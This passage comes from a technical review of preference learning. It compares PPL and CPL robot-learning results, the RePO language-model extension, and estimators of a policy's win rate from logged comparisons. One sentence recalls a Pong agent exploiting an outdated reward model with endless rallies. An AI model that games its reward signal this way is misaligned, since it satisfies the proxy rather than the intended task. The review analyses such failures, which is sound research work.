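Cho and colleagues also ran both methods on the datasets that Hejna and colleagues had used to test CPL. The dense datasets have 2,500 segments, which make about 3.1 million possible pairs, and the sparse ones have 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. CPL averaged 64.0 per cent and PPL 65.0 per cent on the dense data, and 61.9 and 63.1 per cent on the sparse data. Each method scored higher in six of the 12 combinations of task and dataset type. PPL's lead on the sparse data comes entirely from Bin Picking, where CPL's results varied widely between runs (69.1 ± 21.4).

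Both methods' scores changed a great deal between the original dense data and the new dense data from one policy:

| Task | Original generating policy's success rate | CPL, original → new | PPL, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 55.6 | 76.0 → 22.7 | 77.7 → 83.5 |
| Button Press | 15.6 | 24.9 → 64.3 | 30.2 → 79.8 |
| Door Open | 54.0 | 75.5 → 29.0 | 76.7 → 39.3 |
| Drawer Open | 60.1 | 87.6 → 54.0 | 84.2 → 69.2 |
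| Plate Slide | 34.4 | 45.3 → 65.5 | 41.7 → 64.7 |
| Sweep Into | 42.3 | 74.5 → 69.8 | 79.2 → 72.8 |

When the dataset changed, CPL's scores moved by an average of 33 points in absolute terms and PPL's by 23. This difference is smaller than Cho and colleagues suggest when they conclude that CPL is sensitive to the dataset and PPL is robust. The quality of the generating policy probably explains some of the movement, since both methods improved sharply on Button Press and Plate Slide, the tasks on which the original policies had succeeded least often.

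The rollouts in the two datasets also end at different points. Hejna and colleagues' code removed everything after the arm succeeded, so that segments of finished tasks would not dominate the data. Cho and colleagues kept all 250 steps. If the arm succeeds at step 100, the full rollout contains 187 possible 64-step segments, and 87 of them lie entirely after the success, so they show only what the arm does once the drawer is open. Cutting at success keeps the policy labels valid and concentrates the comparisons on opening the drawer.

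The labels also differ in quality. In both papers, the labelling program relied on a critic, a network that estimates the value of states and actions under near-optimal behaviour. Hejna and colleagues trained the critic on the recorded rollouts as well as its own experience, to make its estimates accurate for the states in the dataset. Cho and colleagues skipped this step and acknowledge that their labels may be noisier as a result. All methods learned from the same labels, but the noise may affect some methods more than others.

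The training settings also differ in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so makes it harder for the network to memorise errors in the data. Cho and colleagues list a dropout rate of 0.25 for reproducing CPL's original results and 0 for their other offline runs. They also list a smaller network than the one used by Hejna and colleagues, who had found that dropout helped every method they tried. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), which trains policies with CPL's loss on labels from an AI model, tunes the dropout rate to cope with noisy labels. CPL may therefore have been trained on noisier labels without the dropout that usually protects it against them.

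The same paper reran CPL's published code on four MetaWorld tasks, using a third dataset and oracle labels. Success rates averaged 78 per cent and were generally higher than in the original report. Because CPL's scores vary this much, a large lead over CPL on one dataset is weak evidence for any particular explanation of that lead.

With the new data from one policy, PPL leads CPL by 17 points on the dense version and 21 on the sparse one. Likelihood mismatch can't explain this lead, because data from a single policy contains no differences between policies to misread.

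### How the program made the labels

Cho and colleagues write that the program labelled segments by "estimated regret". For the online tests, they refer to the procedure in an appendix by Hejna and colleagues. For the offline tests, they say they aimed to follow the same procedure, apart from the changes to cutting and to the critic. The procedure scores a segment by the deterministic form of the optimal advantage, which is the summed reward plus the change in V\* from the first state to the last. To estimate V\*, Hejna and colleagues train an oracle policy until it always succeeds, then average the critic's estimates over 64 actions drawn from that policy. The score doesn't depend on what the policy that generated the segment would have done next.

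If two clips from the cup task end at the grip, the program will therefore label a grip on the handle as preferred to one on the rim, whichever policy generated the clips. For clips from μ, PPL's exact score predicts the opposite preference, so the program's label would contradict PPL's prediction in the case that motivates policy labels.

CPL's model of the annotator was therefore correct in these experiments, while PPL's was wrong. With unlimited labels of this kind, CPL would converge to the optimal policy, but PPL with exact divergences generally would not. PPL's better results on limited data may make it a useful algorithm, but they can't show that human labels depend on the policy that generated the segments.

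The policy could still have affected the labels by accident. Hejna and colleagues found it difficult to estimate the optimal advantage for poor behaviour, and several methods that should have given identical answers did not. A critic that never trained on the weaker policy's rollouts is likely to be least accurate in the states that only this policy reaches. Its errors would then be related to which policy generated a segment. A method given that information could partly correct for them, but this would not be evidence about how people judge.

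A direct test would replace V\*(last state) with the value that the generating policy achieves from that state. This is easy in a simulator, which can restore the last state and continue running the policy. If the motivation for PPL is right, its lead over CPL should be larger with labels generated this way, especially on short clips that end before the outcome is clear.

### What the policy labels added

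Cho and colleagues also ran PPL with deterministic pseudo-labels in place of policy labels. On the dense data from one policy, this lowered the average success rate only slightly. CPL was 17 points behind PPL on the same data, so PPL kept most of its lead without policy labels. Because the pseudo-label loss is CPL's loss with more weight on later actions, the remaining lead probably comes from that weighting or from a difference in settings.

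On the dense mixed data, replacing the real policy labels with pseudo-labels substantially reduced performance. This is the best evidence that recorded policies are useful. The program's preference labels didn't depend on which policy generated a segment, so the records must have helped in some other way, and there are at least three possible explanations.

One possibility is that the records contain cleaner actions than the segments do. The experimenters added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the actions during the rollouts. If the records describe the policy before this noise was added, the exact KL version of PPL can pull the learner towards the policy's original action, while CPL uses only the noisy one. PPL would then have better actions to imitate, and this benefit would be unrelated to how annotators judge segments.

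The records may also act as extra labels. A segment from the policy with 50 per cent success will usually beat one from the policy with 20 per cent. Over many pairs, PPL's regulariser therefore pulls the learner towards the better policy even if the critic mislabels some of them, which could matter a lot when the labels are noisy.

If the experiments instead used sampled log-ratios, the recorded probabilities could only change how much each pair counts. Cho and colleagues credit PPL's robustness partly to its ability to adjust "the magnitude of feedback" for different policies, which is consistent with sampled log-ratios. Some pairs may be more informative than others, and the recorded probabilities may happen to give the more informative ones more weight.

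Two easy experiments would help distinguish these explanations. Shuffling the policy records among the segments would show whether it matters that each record is correct. Giving CPL the intended actions instead of the noisy ones would show how much of the gain comes from cleaner data.

### Learning online

Cho and colleagues also compared PEBBLE with an online version of PPL, in which the policy collects its own data during training. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without labels, then learns a reward model from comparisons. PPL skipped the exploration phase. The tests covered five MetaWorld tasks and used the same number of comparisons for each task as PEBBLE's developers had. The two methods achieved similar success rates, and PPL used 8.8 per cent as many parameters as PEBBLE.

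In each comparison, one segment came from the newest policy and the other from a policy picked at random from the last 25. The program drew three times as many segments from the newest policy as it needed, ranked them by regret and kept the top third. It drew the other segments at random. More comparisons generally gave better results, but Cho and colleagues found online learning quite sensitive to how they chose the pairs.

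The comparison shows that PPL can learn efficiently without a reward model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of policy labels, because PEBBLE differs from PPL in almost every component. The experiments did not include an online run of CPL or of PPL with pseudo-labels. Much of the result could be due to the rule for choosing pairs.

### An outside comparison on mixed data

*PAWS*, from a different research group, comes closest to an independent check. It tests several methods on ten MetaWorld tasks, with ten runs each, using segments from four policies ranging from poor to good. One of the methods is "CPL+KL", which the paper describes as related to PPL.

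| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all segments | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| CPL+KL | 42.1 | 67.3 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| PAWS, with its simpler network | 50.8 | 78.3 |

With 500 comparisons, CPL beats imitation by ten points, even though the data come from four policies. Mixed data alone therefore don't make CPL fail. This is further reason to suspect that the cutting, the critic or the settings caused its failure in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

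The comparison between CPL and CPL+KL probably doesn't test PPL, so their near-tie doesn't count against it. *PAWS* uses the baseline implementations of Hejna and colleagues, whose KL variant subtracts the log-probability under a single reference policy learned by imitating the dataset. It doesn't use a separate record for each segment. The oracle's labels have the same limitation as before, since they come from the best policy's log-probabilities and don't depend on which of the four policies acted.

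*PAWS* also includes a small test in which ten people each made 50 comparisons on two tasks. Each run learned from one person's answers. CPL and CPL+KL again scored about the same: 47.5 and 49.0 per cent on Button Press, and 55.6 and 54.8 per cent on Door Open. Imitating all the segments reached 73.6 per cent on Door Open, so neither method made good use of so few human labels.

The paper criticises earlier work, including PPL's tests, for simulating poor behaviour by adding independent noise to expert actions. This isn't quite accurate for PPL, whose tests added the noise to half-trained policies. But the objection has some force, because a clumsy human operator makes related mistakes over many steps, while independent noise affects each action separately. Running PPL itself on this data, with the recorded probabilities of all four policies, would be a much better replication than any comparison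 so far.

### The extension to language models

Kim and colleagues, who include some of PPL's developers, applied the approach to language models in June 2026 as regret-based preference optimisation (RePO). Including a reference policy in the policy deviation theorem gives a score that combines DPO's log-ratio with PPL's look-ahead. The policy label is the list of log-probabilities that the generating model gave to the tokens it produced.

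The experiments fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. For general preferences, four other Qwen models each answered 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini graded every answer on four criteria. The best-graded answer to each prompt became the preferred segment, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected segment. The mathematics data contained over 60,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, all from a single model.

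The table compares RePO with DPO and KTO. KTO learns from individual examples labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and it uses no policy labels. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length. MATH is a set of competition problems, and its scores are averages over five rounds of sampled answers.

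| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B | MATH, 1.7B | MATH, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9 | 23.4 | 44.5 | 48.9 | 56.3 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 30.4 | 63.9 | 54.0 | 66.7 |
| RePO, recorded probabilities | 36.6 | 27.1 | 60.1 | 52.6 | 63.8 |
| RePO, pseudo-labels | 35.0 | 26.6 | 59.9 | 52.3 | 64.0 |

RePO clearly beats DPO in these tests, but KTO leads in four of the five columns. In the repeated mathematics tests with the larger model, KTO also beats both versions of RePO on four of five benchmarks. Other methods can therefore achieve similar gains over DPO without any record of the generating policy.

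Recorded probabilities make little difference in mathematics, as expected, since a single model generated all the solutions. The general preference data come from four models, and with these data the recorded probabilities add 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one, but half a point or less on Arena-Hard. Policy labels may help a little with mixed data, as they did in the robot experiments, but each score comes from a single training run.

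Pseudo-labels can also be used when the learner and the recorded model divide text into different tokens, as models from different families often do. In that case the learner can't compare its token probabilities with the recorded ones. Kim and colleagues therefore used pseudo-labels to train Llama models on data from Qwen models. Llama 3.1 8B Base improved from 20 to 62 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 45 per cent for DPO and 62 for KTO. The instruction-tuned version fell slightly on GSM8K, from 82.0 to 80.4 per cent, but rose from 42 to 46 per cent on MATH.

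The comparison with DPO in mathematics is not entirely fair, because Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO, whose final learning rate was ten times the baselines'. In the general-preference experiments, all methods used the same rate. DPO's MATH score with the larger model also differs between two of the paper's tables (56.7 and 63.7), while RePO's is 65.5 in both. This 7-point discrepancy is as large as many of the differences between methods.

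These experiments don't test whether people's judgements depend on the generating policy either. GPT-5-mini judged finished answers, and in mathematics a program checked the final result, so neither method required predicting how a response would continue. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that PPL's original argument about chance in the environment doesn't apply to text generation, which is deterministic. They rely instead on psychological evidence that people compare what happened with what might have happened. Testing this dependence would require human labels on unfinished reasoning, with known models continuing it.

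Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of unfinished solutions. They removed the last 16 to 80 tokens of correct solutions and added 31,500 training pairs in which the full solution beat the shortened one. On GSM8K, the extra pairs raised DPO's score from 72.6 to 77.7 with the smaller model, while RePO's stayed at about 80. They conclude that RePO already treats incomplete solutions as worse and doesn't need to learn this from examples. But RePO's look-ahead gives late tokens extra weight, which could have the same effect even if regret plays no role. The extra pairs also gave DPO 50 per cent more training data, which would matter more at its low learning rate. Training DPO at RePO's learning rate, with and without the shortened solutions, would show how much of the improvement comes from having more data at a low learning rate.

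## Estimating a policy's value by reweighting logged comparisons

The experiments with PPL and RePO evaluated each policy by running it after training. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot or with real users, developers want some idea of how good a new policy is before they deploy it. They can estimate this from stored comparisons, even though other policies produced all the segments.

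The quantity closest to the data is the win rate, which is how often people would prefer a segment from the target policy π to one from the generating policy μ. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives three ways to estimate it. In the paper's setting, μ generates two independent responses to each prompt, Y₁ and Y₂, and a person picks one.

### Weighting the winners

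Let g(y, y′) be the probability that people prefer response y to response y′, and let Z be 1 if the annotator picks Y₁ and 0 otherwise. For a given prompt, the win rate is

P(π beats μ) = Σ π(y) μ(y′) g(y, y′), summed over all y and y′

Replacing π(y) with μ(y)w(y), where w(y) = π(y)/μ(y) is the importance weight, turns this into an average over pairs that μ generates, namely the average of w(Y₁)Z. The order of the responses is arbitrary, so w(Y₂)(1 − Z) has the same average, and each comparison can count twice:

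P(π beats μ) = ½ E[ w(Y₁) Z + w(Y₂)(1 − Z) ]

Only the winner's term is ever non-zero, so the estimate is half the average weight of the winning responses.

Suppose there are two possible responses, A and B. The generating policy uses them equally often, the target policy picks A 90 per cent of the time, and people prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time (and choose at random between identical responses). The weights are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A wins 60 per cent of the logged comparisons, so the estimate is ½(0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.58, which is the true win rate. Counting each comparison twice reduces the variance per comparison to 0.15, from 0.64 with w(Y₁)Z alone.

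The weighted estimate does not require a model of why people prefer A, such as Bradley–Terry, but it does require the right μ. If the data really came from a policy that picks A 80 per cent of the time, the weights average 1.48 instead of 1, and the estimate is 0.79, although π's true win rate against that policy is only 0.52. Self-normalising (dividing by the average weight) gives 0.53, which is close partly by luck. The normalised figure is the win rate of a policy that picks A 97 per cent of the time, 7 points more often than π, and here that difference happens to have little effect.

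The true win rate also fell from 0.58 to 0.52 because the opponent got better. Developers who want to rank two candidates should therefore evaluate both on the same log. If different policies generated the two responses in a pair, each response's weight has to use the policy that generated it, and the result is the win rate against an equal mixture of the two policies. Robot clips that begin in the middle of a rollout need a further correction, because π would reach different starting states.

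### Predicting the comparisons

The model-based estimate, known as the direct method, fits a model of g to the comparisons, samples new responses from π, and averages the predicted chance that each beats the logged ones. It uses no weights, so it can handle long responses and missing policy labels, but its accuracy depends on the model. If the model scores A and B equally, the estimate is 0.5 however many comparisons the log contains. The model's errors are also likely to be largest for responses that μ rarely produced, which a much-improved π may produce often.

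*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) estimates expected return over several steps by combining a fitted reward with fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards from the last step. At that step, the Q-function is the reward. At each earlier step, a network learns to predict the reward plus the next state's Q-value, averaged over π's actions there. In the cup task, π's lifts are worth 0.83 from the handle and 0.59 from the rim, and weighting these values by how often π uses each grip gives J(π) = 0.782. The method can use transitions collected entirely under μ, and it never multiplies probability ratios.

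Comparisons alone don't fix the zero point of the reward, so Li and colleagues assume that annotators can also choose a third option whose reward is zero. Their error bound has one term for the transition data and one for the comparisons. Each term grows as its data depart from the states and actions π would visit, but the two mismatches add rather than multiply. If the reward is smooth and depends on only a few features, the method needs far fewer comparisons than transitions.

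The bound depends on two strong assumptions. First, the class of Q-functions must stay suitably smooth as the method steps backwards through the task. Without a condition of this kind, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Second, annotators must compare single actions by their immediate reward. An annotator who judges a grip by the lift that will follow violates this assumption.

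### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's mistakes on the logged comparisons. It is the average of

½[ g(π, Y₁) + g(π, Y₂) ] + ½[ w(Y₁) − w(Y₂) ] [ Z − g(Y₁, Y₂) ]

where g is now the fitted model and g(π, Y) is its average predicted chance that a response from π beats Y. If the model is right, Z − g(Y₁, Y₂) averages zero for every pair, so wrong weights have nothing to multiply. If the weights are right, the second part equals the model's error on average and cancels it. For instance, a model that rates A and B equally predicts 0.5. Half of the logged pairs contain one of each, A wins these 20 points more often than predicted, and the weights differ by 1.6. The correction is ½ × ½ × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.08, which restores 0.58.

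| Model's chance that A beats B (true: 0.7) | Data came from | True win rate | Weighted | Model-based | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (0.5, 0.5), as recorded | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5), as recorded | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | (0.8, 0.2), recorded as (0.5, 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.2), recorded as (0.5, 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

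In the last row, the doubly robust estimate is slightly worse than the model alone, so double robustness does not protect against both errors at once. But the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so improving the model from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the bias from 0.031 to 0.016 with the same weights. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, the bias is at most of the order of the preference model's error times the error in the recorded policy. A good model also reduces noise. With 1,000 comparisons and everything correct, the standard error is 0.012 for the weighted estimate and 0.009 for the doubly robust one.

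Xu and colleagues tested this on generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the annotator. A policy trained with DPO had a true win rate of 0.681 over the model it started from. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its outputs with random numbers, and the recorded policy by substituting the language model from before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimate with both parts wrong barely improved beyond 800 comparisons. Having either part correct reduced the error substantially, and with both correct the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. The test confirms the theorem but doesn't cover the usual case in practice, where both parts are somewhat wrong.

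They also trained policies to maximise the estimate minus a KL penalty. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the resulting summaries beat those of seven DPO variants 57.5 to 98.5 per cent of the time, depending on the variant. On dialogue, the version with a Bradley–Terry model did only about as well as DPO.

### Reducing the noise in a training loss

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, apply the same principle to the loss that fits a reward model or a policy. They first train an auxiliary preference model. They then take the ordinary loss, subtract its expected value under this model on the logged pairs, and add its expected value under the model on fresh pairs from μ. If the fresh pairs do come from μ, the two extra terms cancel on average, so a poor auxiliary model causes no bias. A good one removes some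 of the random variation in the labels and in which pairs were logged. In theory, the method brings no gain in large samples if the main model is already correct or if μ always gives the same response.

GPT-4o-mini rated this method's dialogue responses above DPO's in 77 to 81 per cent of comparisons. The hinge loss alone doesn't explain the result, since DPO with the same loss did worse than ordinary DPO. The gain on summaries was modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the reference model. It was trained only on preferred summaries and so differed from the policy that generated the data.

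A similar objection applies to the dialogue result. Anthropic's models wrote those responses, while the reference policy was a Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned, so the extra terms may not cancel. Part of the gain may therefore come from the auxiliary model acting as a second teacher.

### An earlier version for ranked lists

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues had already derived weighted, model-based and doubly robust estimates for lists in 2024. In their setting, a policy draws K different responses in order, and people rerank them. The policy's value is the probability that people rank its first response highest. If A and B are the only responses and K = 2, π's value is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, while its win rate over μ is 0.58.

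This is an odd measure of quality because it compares a policy's responses only with one another. A policy that offers two equally excellent responses scores 0.5, as does one that offers two equally terrible ones. The measure shows whether the policy's probabilities agree with people's rankings, but not whether its responses are better than another policy's.

The paper's best idea, which carries over to other estimators, uses the fact that people's ranking depends on which responses are in the list but not on the order in which the policy drew them. The basic estimate weights each ordered list and counts only lists whose first response won. The improved estimate weights the unordered set, then multiplies by the chance that π would put the winner first. In the example, both policies always draw the set {A, B}, so its weight is 1, and the estimate is 0.9 when A wins and 0.1 when B wins. The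 average is still 0.66, but the variance per list falls from 0.70 to 0.13.

On simulated problems with seven possible responses and 3,000 logged lists, the doubly robust version with sets was the most accurate when the reward model was correct. Adding errors to the reward model made the model-based estimate worse than the weighted ones. Bhargava and colleagues also used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven chatbot responses per prompt. They treated the language model Phi3 as the generating policy and mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3 as targets. Weighting sets worked best for lists of more than two. For pairs, the model-based estimate did well, mainly because most true values were near 0.5, so a constant guess would have been about right.

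*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) applies similar bias corrections to the scores used to rank many models at once on a leaderboard. Its method allows ties and doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

### Weights without recorded probabilities

Sometimes the weights can be derived from the structure of the target policy. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates such policies when the model's provider reveals no probabilities. If a response scores higher than a fraction F of the model's responses, and ties are negligible, its weight is N·F^(N−1). With N = 8, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8 and a median response has a weight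 of 0.06. Estimating F requires only more samples from the model.

Their logs contain numerical rewards instead of comparisons, but the three estimators have the same form, and the paper reports how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contain the truth. These results come from simulations with a deliberately faulty reward model:

| N | Estimator | Absolute bias | Interval width | Intervals containing the true value |
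|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Model-based | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Weighted | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Model-based | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Weighted | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

The model-based intervals are the narrowest but never contain the true value, because they account for sampling noise and not for the model's error. At N = 256, the faulty model makes the doubly robust interval wider than the weighted one. On real school-level maths problems, the weighted intervals were instead 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones.

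### Why long segments are hard

A segment's weight is the product of its per-step ratios, so small deviations from 1 compound. Over 64 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 446, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.001. A few segments with large weights can therefore dominate the estimate.

The effective sample size is the number of on-policy samples whose ordinary average would be roughly as noisy as the weighted average over a batch, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026). Suppose μ chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step and π chooses one of them 55 per cent of the time, so that each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9. Over 64 steps, the effective sample size is 53 per cent of the actual number of segments. Over 640 steps it is 0.17 per cent, so 1,000 segments are equivalent to fewer than two on-policy segments. If π instead chooses one action 60 per cent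 of the time, the effective sample size is 8 per cent after 64 steps.

Developers can anticipate this before they pay for any labels. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the effective sample size of n samples is at most n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence of π from μ. For the cup task, this limit is 26 per cent of n, and the actual effective sample size is 18 per cent. A language model with a KL divergence of 10 over whole responses would need at least 22,000 logged responses for each effective one.

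*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates treatment policies for stroke patients from hospital records, without preference labels. In one analysis, reweighting reduced 44,894 patients to an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21 per cent of the original number, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The paper cites 10 per cent as a common minimum.

The diagnostic can also look good when the log lacks the rare responses with enormous weights, because the remaining weights are fairly even. Their average will then usually be well below 1, so the average is worth checking too. Do and colleagues also plot the smallest and largest trajectory weights, which show whether a few responses dominate.

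### What the usual remedies cost

When every step has its own reward, a reward at step t can't depend on later actions, so its weight can leave out the probability ratios for those actions. This per-decision weighting adds no bias, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that it doesn't always reduce the variance in tasks of fixed length. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that its squared error can grow as 2ᴴ for a task of H steps. The self-normalised version can need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories to reduce the error by a constant. A more basic obstacle with comparisons is that the annotator gives one label for the whole segment, so there are no separate rewards to weight unless a fitted model supplies them.

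A cruder method weights each step by its own ratio and ignores the ratios of earlier steps. The weights stay small, but the estimate still uses μ's distribution of states. In the cup task, weighting outcomes by the lift's ratio alone gives 0.71 instead of 0.782, because the arm still grips the cup as μ does.

Clipping caps the weights. *RAPID* (2025), which trains small language models partly on older responses, multiplies the token ratios across each response and clips the product, and describes this as crucial to stop the weights from growing too large. But clipping reduces the weight of the responses that π favours. With a cap of 1.5 in the example of A and B, the estimated win rate falls from 0.58 to 0.49, so π appears worse than μ. In this case, self-normalising after clipping brings the estimate back to 0.58, with an error of less than half a percentage point.

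Clipping does less harm in a doubly robust estimate, because the weights only multiply the model's errors. Even with the model that rates A and B equally, the clipped doubly robust estimate is 0.565. Developers can also try several caps, or compare estimators that fail in different ways. The stroke study compared a clipped doubly robust estimate with fitted Q-evaluation, and the two differed by 0.055, well above the study's tolerance of 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the gap shrank to 0.007. Agreement between two estimates is only weak reassurance, though, if both depend on the same fitted reward.

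### A higher win rate can mean a lower return

Even a perfect estimate of the win rate may not rank policies by J(π). Suppose one policy returns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, while another always returns 1. The first has twice the expected return. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, people prefer its rollouts only 0.2 × σ(9) + 0.8 × σ(−1) = 41.5 per cent of the time. Winning by nine points raises the win rate little more than winning by four would, because the preference probability is close to 1 in both cases.

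The ranking by win rate also depends on how noisy the annotators are. If they are noisier, so that each point of return shifts their log-odds by only 0.1, the first policy wins 52 per cent of the time. Win rate and J can't rank policies differently when a rollout has only two possible returns. In the cup task, the win rate over μ is 0.5 + 0.231 × (J(π) − J(μ)), or 0.58, so both give the same order.

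There is disagreement over whether developers should care about win rate or expected return. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues for win rate because it is the only evaluation that follows from the way preference data arise. Expected return needs an extra assumption about how preferences relate to reward, and the labels can't fully confirm it. But win rate doesn't measure how much worse one outcome is than another. If dropping a cup has a return of 0 and injuring a person has a return of −1,000, annotators will prefer the dropped cup almost every time, but a policy that rarely injures people will lose hardly any comparisons because of those injuries.

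Xu and colleagues note that, for language models, the two objectives have the same ideal solution under the Bradley–Terry model. For each prompt, the response with the highest reward is also the most likely to beat μ's response. If a policy can't give the best response to every prompt, the two objectives may lead to different trade-offs.

### Comparing fresh rollouts

Developers who can run both policies and pay for new labels don't need importance weights. They still need to know the link function, which turns a difference in return into a preference probability (the logistic function, in the Bradley–Terry model). Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, assume it is known. They change the policy's parameters slightly, run the old and new versions, and ask many people to compare each pair of rollouts.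 Applying the inverse link to the share of votes for the new version's rollout gives the difference between the two returns, and averaging over pairs gives the difference in expected return.

The order of inverting and averaging affects the estimate. In the example above, inverting each pair's probability first gives differences of 9 and −1, whose weighted average is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, the correct answer. Averaging the probabilities first gives 41.5 per cent, which inverts to −0.34 and has the wrong sign.

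Inverting each pair's vote share takes many votes, because the inverse of a unanimous vote is infinite. Zhang and Ying therefore trim extreme shares, so if returns can range from 0 to 10, a unanimous vote counts as a difference of 10. With 100 votes per pair, nearly all the 9-point differences come out as 10, and the estimated gap is about 1.2 instead of 1. With one vote per pair, every vote is unanimous, so each pair contributes either 10 or -10 and the average is a rescaled win rate, which favours the wrong policy.

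A wrong link function also distorts the estimate. Suppose each point of return actually adds 5 percentage points to the preference probability. Inverting with the logistic function then gives a difference of 0.43 instead of 1, though the sign is correct in this example.

In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying assume only that the link increases with the difference in return, is symmetric and smooth, and has a positive slope at zero. Annotators compare batches of rollouts by average return, and a majority vote decides which policy is better. With single rollouts, the vote in the example would favour the constant policy, and adding voters would make that mistake more likely. The policy with the higher mean return wins 53 per cent of the time with batches of two and 68 per cent with batches of ten. The smallest difference in expected return that the method can reliably detect is roughly inversely proportional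 to the square root of the batch size. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average the returns of a large batch accurately.

In tests on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, a program labelled the rollouts using either a logistic or a linear link. The method that assumes a logistic link reached a return of 1,734 with logistic labels and 1,346 with linear ones, while the majority-vote method reached 1,589 and 1,542. Each update used only one pair of rollouts. If each pair also received a single label, inverting the link would only rescale the vote, so the two methods would differ in little more than step size. Zhang and Ying offer a similar explanation, describing the older method, when it assumes the wrong link, as the newer majority-vote method with an uncontrolled learning rate.

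Both methods also assume that people judge a rollout by its return. This assumption is most plausible for complete rollouts whose outcome the annotator can see, and least plausible for clips that stop at the grip.

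## Refitting the reward model as the trained policy changes

Most RLHF systems train the policy on the output of a reward model instead of estimating a win rate from old comparisons. This avoids the large variance of long products of importance weights, but it leaves the reward model fitted to an earlier policy's behaviour. The endless Pong rallies came from such a reward model, fitted only to labels from the start of training. Christiano and colleagues attributed them to the change in the states that the agent visited as it improved. Normally they kept collecting labels throughout training, at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so each doubling of training time added roughly the same number of labels.

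A commenter on the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize* suggests that the cause was instead the 2017 method's lack of a KL penalty, which would have kept the policy close to the behaviour that the reward model had learned from. The two explanations are compatible, since a penalty limits how far the policy moves and therefore how outdated the labels become.

The error enters training through the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise the objective:

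∇J(π) = E[ A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) ], with states and actions drawn from π

The advantage A is computed from the reward model, so if that model ranks two of π's actions in the wrong order, each update makes the worse action more likely. Extra rollouts reduce the variance of the update but don't correct its direction.

### When the old fit is still correct

A reward model can remain accurate after the policy changes. For any pair of segments, let p be the true probability that annotators prefer the first and q the probability under the fitted model. The average loss on that pair is a constant plus the KL divergence of q from p, which is zero only if q = p. The generating policy determines how often each pair appears, and so how much weight its divergence gets. A model that makes every divergence zero has the lowest possible loss under μ, π or any other policy. In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) gives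 this argument for maximum likelihood in general.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that labels them does not. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for many such problems, no method has a better error rate than ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood if the model class contains the true labelling rule. Importance weights then only use the data less efficiently. The data must still vary enough to determine the model's parameters.

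Under misspecification, no model in the class makes every divergence zero, so reducing errors on some pairs means allowing them on others. The errors fall on pairs that the generating policy rarely produces. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this result to work by Shimodaira in 2000. It also cites evidence that importance weights affect neural networks mainly early in training and matter less once the network separates positive from negative examples. Importance weights may therefore have little effect on a large reward model that can fit nearly every label, whether or not the model is correct on new behaviour.

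### A straight line fitted to a curved reward

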